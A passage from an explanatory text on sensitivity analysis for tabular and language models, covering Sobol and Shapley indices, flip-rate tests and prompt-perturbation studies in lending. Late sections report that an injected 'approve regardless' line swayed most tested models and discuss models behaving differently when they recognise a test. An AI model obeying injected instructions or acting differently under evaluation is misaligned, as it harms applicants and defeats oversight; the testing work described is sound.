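Here the analyst fixes all the other inputs, measures how much variance xᵢ still causes, and averages this over the others' possible values. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) point out in *Look at the Variance!* that the difference between the two indices shows how strongly an input interacts with others. They use Sobol indices to study image networks, where interactions are common. For example, covering only the eye or only the mouth in a picture of a face may hardly affect the prediction, while covering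 both changes it a lot.

For the formula above, each input has a variance of 1/3, so the terms have these variances:

Var(2x₁) = 4 × 1/3 = 4/3

Var(x₂) = 1/3

Var(3x₂x₃) = 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1

Var(f) = 4/3 + 1/3 + 1 = 8/3

The first-order indices are therefore 0.5 for x₁, 0.125 for x₂ and 0 for x₃. The remaining share, 1 ÷ (8/3) = 0.375, comes from x₂ and x₃ acting together. Adding it to the indices for x₂ and x₃ gives total indices of 0.5 for x₁, 0.5 for x₂ and 0.375 for x₃. The totals add up to more than 1 because the shared part counts twice.

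| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output, moving one input from the centre | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Slope at the centre | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean squared slope | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Morris μ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Morris μ* | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Morris σ | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| First-order Sobol index | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The Morris figures in the table are averages over the full ranges. A real Morris analysis uses a grid of values and would give slightly different numbers.

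Dropping an input is justified only when its total index is near 0. Dropping x₃ because its first-order index is 0 would remove an input that contributes to 37.5% of the variance.

### What the indices cost

Few real models are simple enough for exact calculation, so analysts estimate the indices from random cases. They draw two tables, A and B, each with N cases. For each input, they make a copy of A and replace that input's column with the one from B. They then run the model on A, on B and on the d mixed tables, which takes N(d + 2) runs. Comparing A with a mixed table shows what happens when only one input changes, from N different starting points:

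Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(case from A) − f(same case with xᵢ from B)]² / Var(f)

With 20 inputs and N = 1,000, the analysis takes 22,000 model runs. An explainable boosting machine finishes them in a fraction of a second. TabICL, the slow foundation model in the heart survey, would need about five minutes at the speed its testers recorded. Computing time is therefore rarely a good reason to use a weaker method on a table of this size.

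For slower models, Scholbeck and colleagues describe the usual practice of screening all the inputs with a cheap method, such as Morris, and calculating Sobol indices only for those that seem to matter. Duan and Ökten (2023), in *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability*, give a mathematical reason why slopes can also serve for screening. If the inputs run evenly from 0 to 1 and vᵢ is the mean squared slope, then

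Tᵢ ≤ vᵢ / (π² × Var(f))

An input with a very small vᵢ must therefore have a very small total index. Another option is an emulator, a fast model that imitates the slow one, but the analyst has to allow for the emulator's errors.

Variance is also not always the right thing to measure. A lender may worry mainly about rare, very large losses, and two inputs with the same Sobol index could affect those losses differently. Some methods, such as the delta index that Sadeghi and Matwin describe, measure how far fixing an input shifts the whole distribution of outputs.

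### How Shapley values relate to Sobol indices

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a reward fairly among the members of a team. Each member receives the average amount that they add when they join, over all the possible groups they could join. The statistician Art Owen proposed dividing a model's variance among its inputs in the same way:

φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [v(u with i) − v(u)] / C(d−1, |u|)

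The sum covers every group u that leaves out input i. v(u) is the share of variance that the group explains, |u| is its size, and C(d−1, |u|) is the number of groups of that size.

If the inputs are independent, each input's Shapley value is its first-order Sobol index plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. In the example, x₂ and x₃ each receive half of their 0.375 interaction. The Shapley values are 0.5 for x₁, 0.3125 for x₂ and 0.1875 for x₃, which add up to 1. Unlike the two Sobol indices, they do not show how much of x₃'s share depends on x₂.

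According to Duan and Ökten, Shapley values are particularly useful when inputs depend on each other. Their drawback is that the number of groups doubles with each additional input, reaching about a million with 20. Duan and Ökten propose a version based on slopes, for which the computation grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. This version measures something slightly different, and for the formula above it ranks x₁ and x₂ as equally important.

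Many machine learning tools use a related method called SHAP. It divides a single prediction, such as one applicant's credit score, among the inputs, instead of dividing the variance over all cases. An input may have a large SHAP value for one applicant and still matter little overall.

The methods measure different things, so they can rank the same inputs differently. Someone who gets different rankings from two methods should first check what each one measures. Sadeghi and Matwin compared several methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They kept the 84 of 784 pixels that each method rated most important and tested how well the digits could be recognised from those alone. The Morris measures μ* and σ and the total Sobol index did best, but with 684 pixels the methods gave nearly the same result. This was one small network and one set of images, so the ranking of methods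 may not hold elsewhere.

### Checking for convergence

The estimates depend on which random cases the analyst draws. In the example, if the output's variance is known, the estimate of x₃'s total index has a standard error of about 0.68/√N. The true value is 0.375. With N = 50, or 250 runs, about 95% of estimates would fall between 0.19 and 0.56, so the analyst could easily rank x₃ above x₁ or think it half as important as it is. With N = 1,000, or 5,000 runs, the range is about 0.33 to 0.42.

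Nobody knows the true indices for a real model, so the analyst has to check the estimates in other ways. One is to double the number of cases and see whether the estimates change. Another is to recalculate the indices many times from random resamples of the existing runs, which gives a confidence interval without running the model again. An estimate below zero is a warning sign, because no true index can be negative.

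The precision needed depends on the question. To find the three most important inputs, the hospital only needs intervals narrow enough to separate the third from the fourth. To drop an input, it needs an interval whose upper end is close to zero.

### Comparing the result with what experts expect

Experts should write down what they expect before they see the result, because it is easy to justify almost any ranking afterwards. The hospital's doctors might list the five inputs that should matter most, the direction in which each should move the risk, and any inputs that should not matter at all.

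Sobol indices cannot confirm whether an input raises or lowers the model's output, because variance has no sign. If blood oxygen has a total index of 0.4, the model relies on it heavily, but the index would be the same if the model treated low oxygen as a sign of health. To check the direction, the analyst also needs a partial dependence plot, which shows the average output at each oxygen level. In a generalized additive model, the curve for oxygen shows this directly.

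If the result surprises the experts, the model may be wrong, the data may contain an error, or the experts may be mistaken. The analysis does not show which of these is true, but it identifies the input to investigate.

### How the analysis can go wrong

The standard Sobol method varies each input independently, which can create impossible cases, such as a patient whose lower blood pressure reading is above the upper one. The model was not trained on such patients, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

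In the earlier example, the two inputs are always equal, so the output of the model 3x₁ − 2x₂ always equals x₁. An analyst who varied the inputs independently would attribute 69% of the variance to x₁ and 31% to x₂, and would find 13 times as much variance as the model produces in use.

Scholbeck and colleagues see some justification for testing a model on impossible cases, since the results accurately show what the model would do, but they question the value of an analysis that no longer reflects anything real. The justification is strongest when a typing error could actually feed the model such a case. For other purposes, they suggest calculating slopes or elementary effects only where the training data are dense. The analyst can also treat the two blood pressure readings as one group, drawing each pair from a real record and calculating a single index for both.

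The choice of input ranges can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose x₃ in the example stands for a sensitive characteristic and the developer wants to show that it hardly matters. The developer could restrict x₂ to values between −0.2 and 0.2 and leave the range of x₃ unchanged. The total index of x₃ would fall from 37.5% to about 3%, although the model is the same. A reviewer should therefore check the ranges of all the inputs, including those that seem unrelated to the question, and ask where each range came from.

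People may also mistake importance for causation. A high Sobol index, like the weight on the cocaine test in the previous section, does not show that changing the input would change the real outcome. Scholbeck and colleagues explain that an analyst needs further assumptions about what causes what to find that out.

### How often published analyses fall short

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers that included a sensitivity or uncertainty analysis and found that 42% failed the basic requirement of properly exploring the space of possible inputs. Many of the analyses varied one input at a time, which left most combinations untested.

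An earlier version of the review, *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), gives figures by field. In economics and finance, eight of 18 papers had a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis and only five had a global one, which varies the inputs together over their whole range. At least 16 of the 18 models were non-linear, so a one-at-a-time analysis could easily have missed something. Global analyses were more common in engineering, where 65 papers included 38 global and 16 one-at-a-time analyses.

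The review is good evidence that peer review does not reliably catch poor sensitivity analysis. It is weaker evidence about the models that hospitals and lenders use, because it covers only highly cited research papers, from many sciences. Someone reading a vendor's report should check whether the analyst varied inputs together before relying on a statement that the model is insensitive to something.

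### What machine learning can take from the field

Scholbeck and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers have reinvented several of these methods. Partial dependence plots, for example, closely resemble terms in a decomposition that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. Scholbeck and colleagues recommend treating the interpretation of machine learning models as a form of sensitivity analysis and adopting several of that field's practices.

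One habit in sensitivity analysis is to define the question before choosing a method. Researchers first decide whether they want to rank the important inputs or identify the unimportant ones, then choose an index suited to that purpose. In machine learning, some researchers say, the method often determines what "importance" means, so scores from different methods are hard to compare.

Another is sensitivity auditing, which goes beyond the calculation to examine the model's purpose and assumptions, how the people affected see it, and whether others can reproduce the result. Such an audit should catch the narrow range for x₂ in the example above, which checking the arithmetic would not reveal.

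They also recommend studying the whole process that produces a model. A developer can vary the training settings, the data or the settings of an explanation method, and see how much the results change. If a small change in the training settings reverses the decision for many applicants, the lender should know this, even if the finished model responds smoothly to its inputs.

The weakness of their proposal is its very broad definition of sensitivity analysis. It includes reading the weights of a linear regression, since each weight is the amount the output changes per unit of its input. Under that definition, the claim that sensitivity analysis matters more than interpretability would mean very little. Their practical advice still applies equally to someone who distinguishes sensitivity analysis from interpretability.

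### Perturbation tests with a pass mark

A Sobol index has no pass mark, so a hospital that needs one to decide whether to accept a model can use perturbation tests instead. These tests change an input in a stated way and compare the change in output with what should have happened. For example, if a laboratory starts reporting blood sugar in different units, the same patient should still get the same decision.

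Patrick Hall, a data science product director, said in Fast Forward Labs' *Interpretability in conversation with Patrick Hall and Sameer Singh* (2017) that he did not know why so few machine learning practitioners stress-tested their models. He thought stress-testing was easy to do with simple sensitivity analysis, and that out-of-range predictions on new data could cause enormous financial losses.

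Hall is right that these tests need little computing. Making ten different changes to 2,000 cases takes 20,000 predictions, slightly fewer than the Sobol analysis above. The main expense is the time experts spend deciding which changes are realistic and how the model should respond. Hall gave no figures for how many practitioners neglect such tests, but later work suggests that their tools have not helped. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared ten evaluation tools and standards and found only one with a ready-made numerical test of whether decisions stay the same after a harmless change in the inputs, and that one was designed for language rather than tabular data.

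RISED, their own framework for testing clinical models before use, includes such a test. It makes a change that should not matter and counts the patients whose decision changes:

flip rate = (patients whose decision changes) / (all patients tested)

The hospital repeats this for a set of changes and averages the results. The default pass mark is an average below 5%, and the ranking of patients must also stay almost the same, with a rank correlation above 0.95 for every change.

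Sampling error affects the verdict. The model passes if the whole 95% interval for the rate of flipped decisions lies below 5% and fails if the whole interval lies above 5%. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. If a change flips 80 of 2,000 decisions, the rate is 4% and the interval is roughly 3.1% to 4.9%, so the model passes. With 90 flips, the rate is 4.5% and the interval is roughly 3.6% to 5.4%, so the result is inconclusive and the hospital would need to test more patients.

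The framework's terms can be confusing because the flip rate for inputs comes under "Reliability", while "Sensitivity" refers to how many decisions change when the hospital moves its alert threshold.

### What the flip rate shows in practice

Bellibatlu and colleagues first tried the framework on a boosted-tree model trained on artificial patient records. The model had a high AUC of 0.961 but failed the flip test, with an average flip rate of 6.4%. The rate ranged from 2.5% for a small rescaling of age to 10.1% for the larger of two amounts of random noise. A developer who tested only the rescaling would have passed the model.

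They acknowledge that the score depends as much on the chosen set of changes as on the model, and they describe random noise as a baseline, not a proper clinical test. They recommend testing changes that the particular hospital expects, such as a new version of the diagnostic codes. They also say that the 5% pass mark is only a starting point. In the artificial example, raising it to 7.5% would have turned the failure into a pass.

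Models trained on four sets of real data passed easily, with flip rates between 0.04% and 2.7%. But a low flip rate does not mean that a model predicts well, since a model that gave the same answer for every input would have a flip rate of zero. The model with the lowest rate, which predicted whether diabetes patients would return to hospital, had an AUC of only 0.636.

The alert threshold may also explain some of the low rates. The evaluation used a default threshold of 50% risk, and only 7.5% of people in one of the surveys had heart disease. Few people in such a group would have an estimated risk near 50%, so few decisions could flip. A hospital that raises alerts at 10% risk should run the test at that threshold.

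The analysis should also count flips among the patients who matter most. In the earlier hospital example, each model raised 400 alerts for 2,000 patients. A flip rate of 2% is 40 patients, and if half of them lose an alert, the hospital loses 20 of its 400 alerts, or 5%. Reporting lost and new alerts separately for each change would show this loss, which a single average hides.

### Choosing between models under added noise

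Noise can also help to choose between models that score about equally well on clean data. Zhang, Tran and Weng (2025), in *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework*, propose doing this with the validation data, the cases that a developer holds back for choosing a model:

1. The developer makes many copies of the validation data and adds random noise to the inputs. Numbers shift slightly, and categories occasionally change to another category.
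2. Each model makes predictions for every noisy copy, without retraining.
3. The developer gives each model a cautious summary of its scores, such as the score that it beats on three-quarters of the copies.
4. The model with the best summary wins.

The true outcomes stay as they are. The researchers considered changing some of them too, but this would penalise a good model more than a poor one, because more of the good model's predictions were correct to begin with.

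They compared the noisy method with ordinary validation on two cancer datasets, using separate data to judge which had picked the better model. In the cervical cancer data, when a clinic could follow up only 10% of patients, the noisy method picked the better model 60% of the time and ordinary validation 27% of the time, and they tied in the rest. In the breast cancer data, the figures were 52% and 20%. When the clinic could follow up at least half the breast cancer patients, neither method had an advantage.

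These results probably overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers report them at the noise level where it had its largest advantage. That level ranged from a standard deviation of 0.000001 for one measure in the cervical data to 0.3 in the breast cancer data. Noise of 0.000001 would hardly alter a real measurement, so robustness to measurement error is unlikely to explain the better choices there. A developer should set the noise from known measurement errors before looking at any scores. The method can then compare an interpretable and an opaque candidate fairly, and show whether the accuracy gap persists under realistic errors in the data.

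### Responsiveness verification

Some changes ought to alter a prediction. A refused borrower who pays off a debt should have some chance of approval, but a model that never changes its prediction would pass every flip test and give this borrower no chance. In other cases, people should not be able to change the prediction at will, such as when the operator of a fake social media account tries to avoid detection.

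Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) test for both problems in *Responsiveness Verification*. They define responsiveness as the probability that a feasible change to a person's inputs produces a target prediction, such as approval. The analyst first describes which changes are feasible, including how one change affects other inputs. A program then draws a random sample of these changes. The analyst runs the model on each one and counts how often the target prediction appears.

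To test whether a prediction is practically fixed, the analyst sets a minimum responsiveness τ and an acceptable chance α of wrongly calling the prediction unresponsive. The sample must then contain more than

log α / log(1 − τ)

changes. With τ = 10% and α = 5%, this means at least 29. If 10% of the feasible changes did lead to approval, the chance of seeing none in 29 attempts would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. With τ = 1%, the analyst needs 299.

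Cheon and colleagues applied the test to models that predict whether released prisoners in New York State will be rearrested, using records of 29,400 people. They allowed the number of past arrests to fall as low as zero and participation in prison programmes to rise, but kept age and other personal characteristics fixed. For 17.3% of the people the model predicted would be rearrested, the prediction was effectively fixed. Allowing age at release or the record of drug abuse to change removed most of these fixed predictions, which showed that the model relied on these facts more than on criminal history.

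Nobody can erase past arrests, so the test shows what the model relies on, not what a prisoner could do about it. "Fixed" means that fewer than 1% of the sampled kinds of change would help, so the group could include a person whose prediction would change only with one rare combination.

The problem also appeared when the team used logistic regression. Cheon and colleagues cite a simple risk score from Pennsylvania that predicted reoffending for every man under 21, whatever his criminal record. Experts could read the score, and outside auditors had checked it periodically, but nobody had noticed that it did this. An interpretable model can therefore benefit from this test as much as an opaque one.

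The description of feasible changes determines the result. In an experiment on detecting automated Twitter accounts, the team chose a model in four ways and measured how many predictions the accounts could manipulate:

| How the team chose the model | AUC | Manipulable predictions, reported | Manipulable predictions, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring manipulation | 0.763 | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| Using only inputs that accounts cannot change | 0.570 | 0% | 0% |
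| Testing with approximate rules for feasible changes | 0.754 | 0% | 57.1% |
| Testing with exact rules | 0.727 | 9.9% | 9.9% |

The approximate rules made a vulnerable model look completely safe. With exact rules, the team found a much more resistant model whose AUC was 0.036 lower. Discarding every input that accounts could change lowered AUC far more. Even the exact rules were the researchers' own assumptions about what such accounts can do.

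Cheon and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the test under several plausible descriptions of the feasible changes. If the result depends on the description used, the developer cannot yet make a reliable claim about the model. Developers can test a language model the same way, by changing the prompt instead of a person's record.

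## Varying the input of a language model

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and produces another text. A lender could put its rules and an applicant's details into a prompt and ask for a decision. Large language models are opaque, so a lender that uses one must rely heavily on tests that change the input. The perturbation tests in the previous section still apply, but they are harder to run on text.

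An analyst can measure a language model's sensitivity to wording only for a chosen list of prompts, because people can write the same application in endless ways and nobody knows how likely each version is. A different list could give a different result. A credit score, by contrast, has a range, and the lender's records show how common each value is.

The answer may also change when the prompt stays the same. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and usually picks partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, but even a temperature of zero does not always remove it. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) put 100 moral questions to five models, three of them at temperature zero. The verdict differed between identical runs on up to seven of the questions, depending on the model and its settings.

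Finally, someone has to judge whether two prompts mean the same thing. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) acknowledges that researchers cannot verify this exhaustively. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 altered questions, and it found only five that failed this test. Some of the failures came from deleting small words such as "of" or "to", which can make a quantity ambiguous. A lender who rewords "at least 680" as "above 680" faces the same risk, because the new wording changes the decision for an applicant who scores exactly 680.

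### How to run the test

1. Collect cases with a known correct decision.
2. Write changes that should not affect the decision, such as different wording, another layout, a new order of facts or an irrelevant story.
3. Write changes that should affect it, such as a different value for a decisive fact.
4. Have people or other models check the changes before anyone sees the tested model's answers.
5. Run the original and every changed version several times.
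6. Compare the differences between versions with the differences between identical runs.

The third step detects a model that refuses everyone. The fourth prevents testers from keeping only the changes that give the result they want. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which tests whom or what a model would attend to first in an emergency, follows the fourth step. Two judges had to accept each paraphrase, and the researchers discarded rejected ones without repairing them. They ran the paraphrases of the remaining 262 prompts four times each and found no reliable shift in four models.

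### A loan example

This case comes from *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026), but the results given here are invented. A lender requires a credit score of at least 680, and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to refuse. The lender runs each version of the prompt 20 times.

| Version of the prompt | Approvals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 2 |
| Different wording | 1 |
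| Facts in a different order | 2 |
| Added story of hardship | 5 |
| Added neutral story of the same length | 2 |
| Credit score changed to 700 | 19 |

The model responds to the decisive fact, as it should. The hardship story may also have an effect. The neutral story is the right comparison, because it shows what happens when the prompt merely gets longer. The approval rates are 25% and 10%, so:

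difference = 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15

standard error = √(0.25 × 0.75 / 20 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 20) ≈ 0.12

95% interval ≈ −0.08 to +0.38

The result is consistent with either no effect or a very large one. If the rates stayed the same over 200 runs of each version, the interval would shrink to about 8 to 22 points, and the lender could conclude that the story affects the decision.

Running each version only once would be misleading. If the model approves this applicant 10% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), which a tester could easily mistake for sensitivity to wording.

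Repeated runs are less useful for estimating an average over many cases. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed number of runs on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Running every question three times with the same prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using more questions first and then more prompts. A lender estimating an overall approval rate should therefore test more applications, and use repeated runs to study individual ones.

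### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, built Brittlebench to measure how harmless changes to a question affect a model's accuracy. They used four groups of changes:

- word-level changes: typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, and missing minor words such as "the";
- padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt;
- additions: a persona for the model, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase; and
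- paraphrases by another model, GPT-4o.

They applied these changes to six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
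| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Putting quotation marks around the prompt caused the largest loss, cutting the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5% to 21.9%. Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the other models may be robust to rewording, or that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by using more standard language.

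The word-level losses probably overstate what a lender would see. The default setting gives each word a 50% chance of typos, far more than in most applications. Random runs of up to ten spaces hurt Claude Opus 4.5 more than any other change, but few people would type them. For two of the open models, though, accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added more typos to the prompts, so a lender can choose a realistic number of typos from its own records.

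The changes also altered the ranking of the six Qwen and Llama models in 63% of cases. A lender choosing between two similar models should therefore compare them on prompts like those it will use.

### Dividing the variance

Brittlebench also separates questions that a model finds difficult from questions whose result depends on the form of the prompt. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

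Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The second part of the variance comes from differences between versions of the same question. Suppose a model answers ten questions, each in many versions. It always gets six right, always gets two wrong, and gets the other two right in half the versions. Its accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each of the two unstable questions has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the other eight have none, so the average over all ten is 0.05. Differences between versions therefore account for 0.05 / 0.21, or about 24%, of the total variance.

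Romanou and colleagues found a share of roughly half for most of the Qwen and Llama models, and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They ran each version only once, so these shares include any random variation between identical runs, and they treat the shares as upper limits on the effect of the prompt.

A high share also does not necessarily mean that a model is worse. If the model in the example learned to answer the two questions it always got wrong, its accuracy would rise to 90% and the total variance would fall to 0.09. The prompt's share would then rise to 56%, even though the two unstable questions would be just as stable as before.

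Messing reports a much smaller figure for MMLU, where prompt wording explained 2.7% of the variance and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% over four prompts. This is compatible with Brittlebench because Messing measured the uncertainty of the average score, in which changes to individual answers can cancel out. The four prompts also kept the questions and answer format intact, whereas Brittlebench damaged the text.

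### Is the model unstable, or the scoring?

Some researchers think prompt sensitivity comes largely from how people score the answers. A program that looks for "B" may reject a correct answer because the model wrote out the option instead. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this with 12 prompt templates and seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared this kind of rigid scoring with scoring by a second language model, which judged whether each answer matched the correct one.

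On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small model, ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under rigid scoring. When the judge scored the answers instead, the standard deviation between templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. Hua and colleagues concluded that prompt sensitivity may be due more to how models are evaluated than to a flaw in the models.

The argument probably explains part of the Brittlebench results too. When Romanou and colleagues put worked examples and quotation marks in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B got 10.7% right. Guessing among four or five options would give at least 20%, so the model probably often failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. On a programming test, word-level changes cut the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%, largely because models copied the broken words into their code. A lender should count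 unreadable answers separately from wrong decisions, since it can send the unreadable ones to staff.

But Hua and colleagues' data show that scoring is only part of the explanation. Human annotators checked the answers to a sample of questions and found that only 73% of the questions were answered either correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12. On GPQA, the figure was 52%. The averages were stable partly because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

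In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found the same pattern in newer models. They put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before each question. A language model graded the answers, so rigid scoring cannot explain the result. They also resampled the runs without added text to estimate how much change random variation alone would produce, and subtracted that amount.

GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of four tests. But on GPQA, its accuracy on a typical question changed by 4.9 points, and its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 12.2 points. For Mistral Large 3, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 53.2 points. The affected questions differed from model to model, so a lender that identifies the vulnerable applications for one model cannot assume that the same list applies to another.

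A judge can also introduce instability. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a small test, with ten questions and two judges, in which rewording the judge's instructions changed which of two answers it preferred in 5 of 20 cases. Hua and colleagues' judge had the easier task of checking an answer against a known one. A lender that asks for a plain "approve" or "refuse" may not need a judge.

Letting a model reason before it answers only sometimes makes it less sensitive to changes in its input. In Brittlebench, reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under three word-level changes from 2.8 points to 2.4. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tests models that score a robot's progress from images, found that reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrasing but Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

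### Emotional stories in decisions with fixed rules

Chun and Elkins tested whether an emotional story changes a decision that should depend only on rules. They wrote nine cases about loans, emergency triage and grade appeals. In the loan case above, one version added a vivid account of insecure housing and personal danger, while another added a neutral passage of about the same length. A third raised the credit score from 672 to 700, which should turn a refusal into an approval.

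They ran each prompt 20 times on eight models: GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B. Compared with the neutral passage, the emotional story changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4). The whole interval lies within the ±3 points they had set as negligible. When they changed a decisive fact, the models gave the right decision 82% of the time overall, but only 44% and 55% in two of the grade appeals.

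The researchers also looked for conditions under which the result would not hold. Removing the instruction to ignore the story made little difference. In the hardest version, they also deleted the rule against considering personal stories and placed the story among the facts. The shift was +2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. They call this negligible, but the interval extends well beyond their own margin, so the test does not rule out a shift that would matter to a lender.

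This stability is compatible with the fragility in Brittlebench because the two studies measure different things. Chun and Elkins compared two passages of similar length, so any effect of simply adding text would cancel out. Brittlebench did not control for added text. Emotional phrases lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 4.1 points there, but giving it a persona lowered it by 4.0, so emotion may not have caused the drop.

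The tasks also differed in difficulty, since many Brittlebench questions are harder than comparing 672 with 680. Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant text tended to have somewhat larger effects on questions where a model was already uncertain. In an unclear grade appeal about whether a student had made "substantial progress", Chun and Elkins measured a shift of +8.2 points, though the interval, −1.5 to +17.9, included zero. A lender whose staff use judgement in borderline cases should test those cases separately.

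Another addition, a single line at the start of the prompt telling the model to approve regardless, raised the approval rate from 34% to 85%. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed, but the other seven models mostly followed the instruction. Applicants normally cannot write in that part of the prompt, so the lender would still need to test what happens when such a line appears in an applicant's statement.

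Chun and Elkins say the effect of emotional stories was about a hundred times smaller than framing effects in people. That comparison is weak because they took the human figures from other studies. Loan officers who saw the same nine cases might have done better or worse.

### Changing only a name or group

In 2017, Norvig suggested changing an input slightly to see whether the decision changes. With text, a tester can look for discrimination this way by changing only the applicant's name or stated group. The tester should use several names for each group, since a single name may also suggest an age or social class.

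Madur ran a small test of this kind on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each of ten moral questions had three versions that differed in a characteristic such as race, religion or age. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's verdict varied between versions on three questions, GPT-5.5's on two, and Claude's and Gemini's on one each. With reasoning, DeepSeek's and GPT-5.5's verdicts each varied on only one question.

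These numbers are too small to rank the models. Every model gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases, so a change on one question in ten could come from wording or chance as easily as from the group. Some versions changed a person's criminal record or occupation, which might legitimately affect a moral judgement. Madur counted only whether the verdict changed, not which group the change favoured.

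A lender needs to know whether the changes in the model's decisions favour one group. Suppose it submits 500 applications twice, first with a name typical of group A and then with one typical of group B. The model approves 15 applications only under the group A name and 5 only under the group B name, so the approval rates differ by 10 / 500, or 2 percentage points. If the names made no difference, random variation between runs should favour each group equally often, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time. A consistent lean towards one group is therefore evidence of bias.

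### What a low sensitivity score leaves out

As with models for tabular data, a stable language model can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Adding irrelevant text changed its accuracy on a typical question by only 1.0 point, but it answered just 3.8% of the questions correctly without the text, so it had few correct answers to lose. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) found that prompts with similar accuracy could differ widely in stability when Llama 3 70B extracted facts from medical records. A lender therefore has to measure both accuracy and stability.

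A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If every version of a prompt looks like a test, the model's answers may agree and still differ from those it gives to real applicants. Researchers try to measure this recognition from a model's internal activity, using prompts that announce an evaluation. According to *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), the scores depend heavily on which prompts the researchers choose, and changing the prompts changes how the models rank. A low published score is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot recognise a test, and a high score would not show that recognising one changes its decisions.

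The lender can reduce the risk by building its tests from past applications and sending them through the same software, in the same format, as live ones. It can then compare the test decisions with those for similar applicants in normal use. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the test, even if the flip rate is low.

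## Using interpretability to find faults

The tests in the previous two sections show how a model responds to a change, but the developer still has to work out why. Many researchers think interpretability is most useful at that point, during development, when engineers can use it to find and repair faults. They think it is much less useful to people who use the finished model or are affected by its decisions.

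The best argument for this view is that an engineer can use an unreliable clue. If a chart suggests that a model relies on something it should ignore, the engineer can change the data, retrain the model and see whether the suspicion was right. A false lead wastes an afternoon. A nurse who receives an alert, or an applicant who reads a refusal letter, cannot run that check, so the explanation they get needs to be correct the first time.

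### Who uses explanations in practice

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. Most of them struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and they hoped the tools would help. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used explanations.

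The published examples cover eight systems, from loan decisions to smile detection. The explanations went to machine learning engineers in five of them and to other staff, such as loan officers and content moderators, in the other three. None went to the people the decisions affected.

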